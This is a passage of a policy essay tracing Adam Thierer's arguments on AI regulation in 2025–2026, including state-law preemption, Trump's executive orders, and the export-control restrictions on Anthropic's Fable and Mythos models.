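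Richards also disputed Thierer's history of the internet. Thierer credited federal restraint in the 1990s for America's success, but Richards pointed out that states had since required website privacy policies and notice of data breaches, and had regulated facial recognition. Without state privacy and security laws, he said, people would still be afraid to give Amazon their credit card numbers. Neither man could show what would have happened otherwise, but Richards's examples undermine the idea that the internet developed under national rules alone.

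Jamie Raskin of Maryland, the Judiciary Committee's senior Democrat, defended the patchwork of state laws. He said states had passed laws on child labor, wages and pollution before Congress wrote national ones, and that Congress had learned from them. A moratorium, he argued, would remove state laws without replacing them. He asked Richards whether there was any precedent for that, and Richards could not think of one.

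The precedents in Thierer's written statement included the 1998 internet tax law he had cited in March, which bound the states for three years, according to R Street Institute's *AI laws could stifle innovation, but broad preemption would be 'reckless'*. Another was the Airline Deregulation Act of 1978, which barred states from regulating air fares and routes just as the federal government was giving up control of them. But both laws dealt with much narrower subjects than AI.

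Representative Hank Johnson, a Georgia Democrat, worried that preemption would also wipe out lawsuits under common law, which judges develop case by case. Parents whose children had died after using chatbots were in the room, and some were suing AI companies. Thierer replied that general laws would stay in force and that courts should "throw the book at bad actors".

Whether they could do so would depend on the wording. Johnson cited Riegel v. Medtronic, in which the Supreme Court held that a federal ban on additional state "requirements" for medical devices also blocked some injury suits. In his written statement, Thierer quoted the same law as an example of Congress preempting state rules. If Congress copied that law's wording for AI, it could block the lawsuits he was counting on. Frazier and the subcommittee's chair, Darrell Issa, a California Republican, agreed that common law would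 survive unless Congress clearly overrode it, but a bill could settle the matter by expressly protecting such suits.

The two sides agreed on some points, despite the word "reckless." Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, asked Richards how a company could cope if 17 states set different testing rules for one model. Richards admitted it would be "very challenging" and said he would welcome a reasonable federal law that preempted state ones. Much like Thierer, he thought the states' role was clearest in the deployment of AI. Thierer told Lieu that Congress could build on ideas from California and New York.

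They still differed over whether states could write new AI-specific rules before Congress had acted. Zoe Lofgren, another California Democrat, objected that the administration's cost-cutters had "eviscerated" NIST, the agency Thierer wanted to put in charge. Thierer had suggested more funding for NIST, but until it got that money, his plan would transfer powers from the states to an agency that might not be able to use them.

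### Whether funding pressure fits his federalism

Thierer answered Raskin's defense of the patchwork by arguing that federalism does not mean "states' rights". The argument appears in R Street Institute's *Congress Has Fresh Chance to Address AI Governance* (2025), the November article that gave the larger Colorado forecast. The article has no byline, but the writer calls *The Delicate Balance*, Thierer's 1999 book on federalism, his own. In his account, the founders gave Congress power over interstate commerce because conflicting state trade rules had nearly ruined the young country. He says states keep broad authority over local matters while Congress protects the national market.

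That account supports preemption by Congress more strongly than it supports the funding condition. Thierer accepted that the White House could use "budget strings" against states that over-regulate AI matters "that are interstate in character". Under the plan, agencies were instead to ask whether a state's rules might make federal money less effective, so a state could lose a grant because of a rule on AI in its own schools, a matter Thierer would leave to the state.

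The funding condition may also be least effective where Thierer most wanted it to work. A state that loses a grant keeps its law, so California could give up the money and go on regulating companies that sell nationwide, while a poorer state with a modest law might give in. Thierer did say that the best solution was for Congress to act rather than leave the matter to this administration or later ones, which is the more consistent part of his position.

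### The executive order of December 2025

In the November article Thierer urged Congress to put a multi-year pause and some federal AI rules into the annual defense bill. Trump asked congressional Republicans to put a federal standard in the same bill. The attempt failed, according to Reason's *Donald Trump Tries To Override State AI Regulations via Executive Order* (2025), and on 11 December Trump signed an order against state AI laws.

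At the signing he said that companies could not succeed if they needed "50 different approvals from 50 different states", as Axios' *Trump signs executive order targeting state AI laws* (2025) reported. He gave several agencies work to do:

- The Justice Department would set up an AI Litigation Task Force to challenge state laws in court.
- The Commerce Department would review state AI laws and refer potentially unlawful ones to the task force. It could also withhold money under a federal broadband program from states with "onerous" AI rules, according to The Regulatory Review's *President Trump Targets State AI Regulations* (2026).
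- The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) would consider a national reporting and disclosure standard for AI models that would override conflicting state rules.
- The FTC would explain how the federal law against deceptive practices preempts state laws that require AI models to alter truthful answers.

The broadband provision went beyond the July plan, which had covered only AI-related funds. Trump also asked his advisers to draft a preemption bill for Congress that would leave some subjects, including child safety and data-center infrastructure, to the states.

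The Brennan Center's *Trump's AI Order Is More Bark than Bite* (2025) argued that a president has no constitutional power to preempt state AI laws by executive order, and that Congress had not given him any. The order could still frighten states into dropping laws that a court might have upheld. Scott Wiener, the California state senator who wrote his state's frontier-model law, promised to go to court if the administration tried to enforce the order. In The Daily Signal's *Trump's Executive Order on AI Might Be a Bridge Too Far*, scholars from the conservative Heritage Foundation agreed that a patchwork of state laws could hurt startups but saw no reason for a national policy to displace state efforts to protect children.

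R Street called the order "a welcome development" in an unsigned statement, *Trump AI Executive Order Targets State Regulatory Overreach To Protect National Markets*. The institute described the order as a short-term measure that could put "partial guardrails" on state regulation until Congress acted. It also warned that agencies should not use the order to expand their powers without clear authority from Congress, or to impose new obligations on the states.

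Those warnings apply to two parts of the order. A disclosure standard from the FCC would be a new federal rule for AI developers, and Congress probably has not given the FCC the power to write one. The statement says only that the FCC would help examine state laws. It also mentions the threat to states' broadband grants without objecting, although a state that had to drop an AI law to keep its grant might well call that a new obligation.

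Thierer responded briefly under his own name in an early 2026 article with Frazier, which took a similar position. They agreed with Trump that Congress should leave governments' own use of AI and local decisions about data centers to the states, and they wanted limits on how far federal agencies go in regulating AI. They didn't mention the task force or the broadband money, and spent most of the article on what Congress should do. In January 2026 Thierer also signed Americans for Prosperity's *AFP Federal AI Preemption Coalition Letter* (2026). By April Congress had still not enacted a comprehensive framework, according to Center Forward's *Navigating a National Patchwork* (2026).

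## Federal controls on frontier models in 2026 and Thierer's response

In early 2026 the administration still wanted Congress to override state AI laws. The legislation the White House proposed on 20 March would preempt most of them but offered little federal governance to replace them, according to Tech Policy Press' *Trump's Anthropic Ban Is Lawless. Congress Must Respond With a Law*. Within three months the administration had ordered a review process for frontier models and forced a leading American company to withdraw two of its products.

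The change began with Mythos, a model from the AI company Anthropic. Anthropic announced a preview version in April but decided it was too good at finding software vulnerabilities for general release, according to the Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic Releases Fable, the US Government Restricts it*. Defenders and attackers both look for such flaws, either to fix them or to break in.

### From "proven safe" to a voluntary review

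In May, Kevin Hassett, director of the White House National Economic Council, said the administration was studying an order that would require advanced AI systems to be "proven safe" before release. He compared the idea to the Food and Drug Administration's review of medicines. The White House later appeared to soften that position, as the Center for Data Innovation's *Pre-Approval for AI Models Would Slow Innovation Without Improving Safety* (2026) noted.

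Thierer criticized Hassett's idea in *An FDA for AI Would Make America Less Safe*, a post on Out of Control written with Neil Chilson, head of AI policy at the Abundance Institute. They wrote that regulators are blamed when a drug has an unexpected effect, but not when patients die waiting for it. They cited the heart drug propranolol, which the FDA approved three years after it became available in Europe. A drug typically takes 10 to 15 years to develop, while AI models are often released and replaced within 10 to 15 months. They argued that large companies could survive the delays but startups and open-source developers could not. They called an FDA-style system a "shocking policy reversal" for an administration that had promised a "try-first" approach.

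The comparison with drugs illustrates the harm of delay well, but it fits the fear about Mythos less closely, because a bad drug mostly harms the people who take it, while a hacker can use a model to attack people who never used it. Chilson and Thierer did accept some government action, namely voluntary testing, early access for cybersecurity defenders and "rapid response to concrete threats".

Trump planned to sign an order in late May but canceled the ceremony after Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and David Sacks, who had by then left his post as AI adviser, lobbied against it, as Lennett reported in *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (2026). He signed a revised version on 2 June. In the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), he gave agencies 60 days to set up a review:

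- The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models count as "covered frontier models", based on classified tests of their hacking ability.
- Developers may give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. The May draft had allowed 90 days.
- Developers and the government together choose the partners who get early access, so that they can strengthen the security of critical infrastructure.

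Trump added that nothing in this part of the order authorized a mandatory license, preclearance or permit for new models.

Thierer agreed that the order stopped short of formal licensing, but he did not believe it was really voluntary. Lennett quotes him as calling it a "significant win for the military-industrial complex and the continuing fiction of 'voluntarism'". He expected such an open-ended order to give officials more ways to control AI, possibly including its content.

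The text somewhat supports Thierer's view of the military's role. He had wanted NIST and CAISI to oversee frontier models, and the Commerce Department had already signed agreements for CAISI to test the models before release, according to Lawfare. Trump instead gave the lead to the Treasury, the NSA and the Department of Homeland Security's cybersecurity agency, and required them only to consult NIST.

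### The directive against Anthropic

On 9 June Anthropic released two versions of a new model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was available to the public. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a few trusted partners for cyber defense.

Three days later the Commerce Department used its export control powers to bar foreign nationals from both models, including those working for Anthropic in the United States. Officials acted after Amazon reported a way around Fable's safeguards, and they gave Anthropic 90 minutes to take the models down, according to Axios' *Anthropic-U.S. battle highlights AI power struggle* (2026). Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it shut off both models for everyone.

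In his first response, on X, Thierer wrote that Anthropic had "relentlessly raised the regulatory temperature in Washington" by inviting far-reaching controls, according to Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington’s Missing AI Safety Playbook*. Two days before the directive, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called for mandatory testing by outside experts. But Thierer also called the government's action "a significant escalation in the politicization of AI" and in central control over advanced computing.

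Anthropic's warnings may well have influenced the mood in Washington, but Amazon's report triggered the directive. The charge of politicization is plausible but unproven. Tech Policy Press reported that the administration had also sought to bar federal agencies and contractors from using Anthropic's models. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* argued that such hostility made it hard to tell whether officials were worried about safety or wanted to crush a company they disliked.

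On 14 June Thierer and Chilson made a fuller argument in Out of Control's *What’s Worse Than an “FDA for AI”?*. They thought the directive was worse than FDA-style red tape because a few officials had forced a company to withdraw a product used by millions, without publicly explaining why. Companies would hold back new models, they argued, if they could not tell what would trigger the next order. They pointed out that every AI model, like all software, has vulnerabilities that need patching. They also suspected that Anthropic might benefit, since the government had set a precedent for blocking a model and requiring a license. Days earlier, they noted, the company had called on governments "to block or deter" the deployment of models that posed a significant risk of catastrophic harm.

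In the post, Chilson and Thierer compare the directive with the AI Action Plan. They wrote that in July 2025 the administration had treated AI as a general-purpose technology with enormous private uses. They said the directive "signals a change" and that the administration was increasingly "treating AI like a weapon".

The change was real, but they overstated the contrast. The plan had also recommended security testing of frontier models, in partnership with developers, and tighter export controls on chips and chipmaking equipment. But forcing a company to withdraw a released model went well beyond either. Meanwhile, the administration had become more willing to loosen controls on advanced chips for China. The Just Security essay quotes Dean Ball, a former AI adviser to the administration, calling the directive "baffling" for that reason.

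The directive is also an awkward case for permissionless innovation, because Thierer had counted product recalls among the existing remedies for harm. The Commerce Department acted after release, in response to a reported flaw, which looks more like a recall than a premarket review. But the flaw was a possible route to misuse, officials had published no standard for judging it, and Anthropic now needed a license to distribute the models. Those facts make Thierer's objection strong, even though acting after release fits his principle.

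Chilson and Thierer wanted Congress to pass a "balanced statutory framework for frontier model safety", with clear standards, transparent procedures and civilians in charge. They did not say which agency should run it, whether testing would be compulsory, or how dangerous a model would have to be before the government could stop it. Thierer's earlier choice was CAISI, which had a budget of $15 million. The Institute for Progress estimated that CAISI needed $84 million a year to carry out its work under the Action Plan, according to Axios' *Inside the alternative playbook to AI regulation* (2026).

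### How the restrictions ended

OpenAI faced a milder restriction later that month. On 26 June it released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of trusted partners, at the government's request. OpenAI said this kind of process should not become "the long-term default". The White House cleared a wider release after technical testing and talks with the company, and OpenAI scheduled it for 9 July, as Holmberg reported in *ChatGPT creator to launch 'strongest model yet' after delay* (2026).

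By then the government had lifted the controls on both Anthropic models. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the controls ended on 30 June, after the government let some American organizations use Mythos 5 again on 26 June. Fable 5 returned on 1 July. Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked the technique in Amazon's report more than 99 percent of the time, although it also blocked harmless coding requests more often. The company promised the government earlier access to its most powerful models, along with staff and computing power for testing.

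Chilson and Thierer had predicted that once the controls ended, Anthropic would propose FDA-style licensing in their place. They were partly right. Anthropic asked for "strong regulation" that would apply equally to all frontier developers, but in its announcement it proposed a voluntary industry standard and did not mention licenses.

The review process that Trump ordered on 2 June remained in place. Axios reported in *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft of the framework, and that a White House official said it was complete by the deadline at the start of August. The administration did not publish it. Stan reported in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (2026) that officials showed it to selected companies and largely left out smaller and open-source developers.

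In September more than 25 organizations from the left and right signed Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), asking Trump to release the framework. The framework was still secret on 13 October, when Conner published *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026). The biggest laboratories had commented on the rules, while many of their smaller competitors had not seen them. This supports what Chilson and Thierer wrote in May about approval systems favoring large companies.

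### Licensing, light touch or necessary security

Analysts disagreed about how far the administration had moved. In *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order*, the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, concluded from the June order that the administration still had little appetite for regulating AI companies. Senator Bernie Sanders likewise thought the order did little, and complained that it did "almost nothing to protect Americans".

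Others saw the order as licensing in practice. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) argued on 26 June that the order had in effect set up involuntary preapproval, and cited the restrictions on Fable and GPT-5.6 as proof. In *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026), the liberal Center for American Progress called the framework "voluntary" in name only. The libertarian Cato Institute noted that the White House had turned to export controls despite stating in the order that it was not setting up a licensing regime.

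CSIS was right about the text of the order, but the text mattered little because Trump's disclaimer covered only the order's own review process and did not stop the Commerce Department from using export control law ten days later. After that, any company that refused a request to delay a model had reason to fear a directive. Thierer's doubts about "voluntarism" therefore look well founded. But two cases in one month show only that officials could hold back a model. While the framework is secret, it is hard to know whether every frontier model needs their permission.

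The best argument for intervention is that the danger was real. Stratechery's *Anthropic’s Safety Superpower* accepted that the new models were probably better at finding and exploiting security flaws, and noted that users can get around safeguards once a model is public. Yusuf Mahmood of the America First Policy Institute, a pro-Trump think tank, welcomed national security testing in *AFPI Responds to New AI EO* (2026), but he was praising the voluntary tests in the June order and wrote before the directive.

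Later evidence weakens the case for the directive itself. Anthropic reported that several less capable models could find the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tested could reproduce the one demonstration of an attack. It also said CAISI's researchers considered its safeguards extraordinarily strong. Anthropic had an interest in these findings, but it named the models, including competitors', so others could check.

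Officials did not have those results on 12 June, so a short pause to investigate might have been reasonable. The lack of any public standard is harder to excuse, because the government had some time to prepare one. Hyperdimensional's *Leviathan Waking* pointed out that Anthropic had announced the restricted release of Mythos Preview nearly 60 days before Trump signed the June order.

Chilson and Thierer's reply that all software needs patching is incomplete too, because an attacker can do serious damage before a patch arrives. The law they wanted would probably need an emergency power, and they did not say what limits that power should have. Like them, LawAI thought the administration had created de facto licensing and called for federal legislation on the national security risks of the most advanced systems.

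### Data centers and the midterm elections

By the fall Thierer was also worried about local resistance to the plan's second pillar, infrastructure. In September he discussed the growing battles over data centers and electricity on R Street Institute's podcast *Let People Prosper* (2026). In a signed contribution to R Street Institute's *What the Midterms Mean for Technology and AI* (2026), published on 4 November, he predicted that data-center moratoriums would become "more onerous" and that state and local governments would add more and more conditions before issuing any permits.

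The Action Plan could do little about this, because faster federal reviews and offers of federal land don't help a developer whose county won't let it build on private land. Thierer's view of federalism also limits the remedy, since he and Kevin Frazier had agreed earlier in 2026 that Congress should leave local decisions about data centers to the states.

The midterm elections gave Democrats control of both chambers of Congress. Thierer thought they were unlikely to pass comprehensive federal AI legislation and would spend more effort on investigations and subpoenas than on working with the White House. He expected states to pass more laws instead, first on chatbots, deepfakes and algorithmic pricing, and then on robots. He thought the costs would fall heavily on smaller companies that build AI applications, and he feared for open-source AI.

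That forecast is plausible, but deadlock would have causes other than a Democratic majority. Republicans controlled both chambers in 2025 and 2026 without passing a moratorium or a federal standard, and some Democrats were open to a federal standard. At the end of 2026, Thierer had neither the national framework nor the moratorium he had asked for in March 2025.
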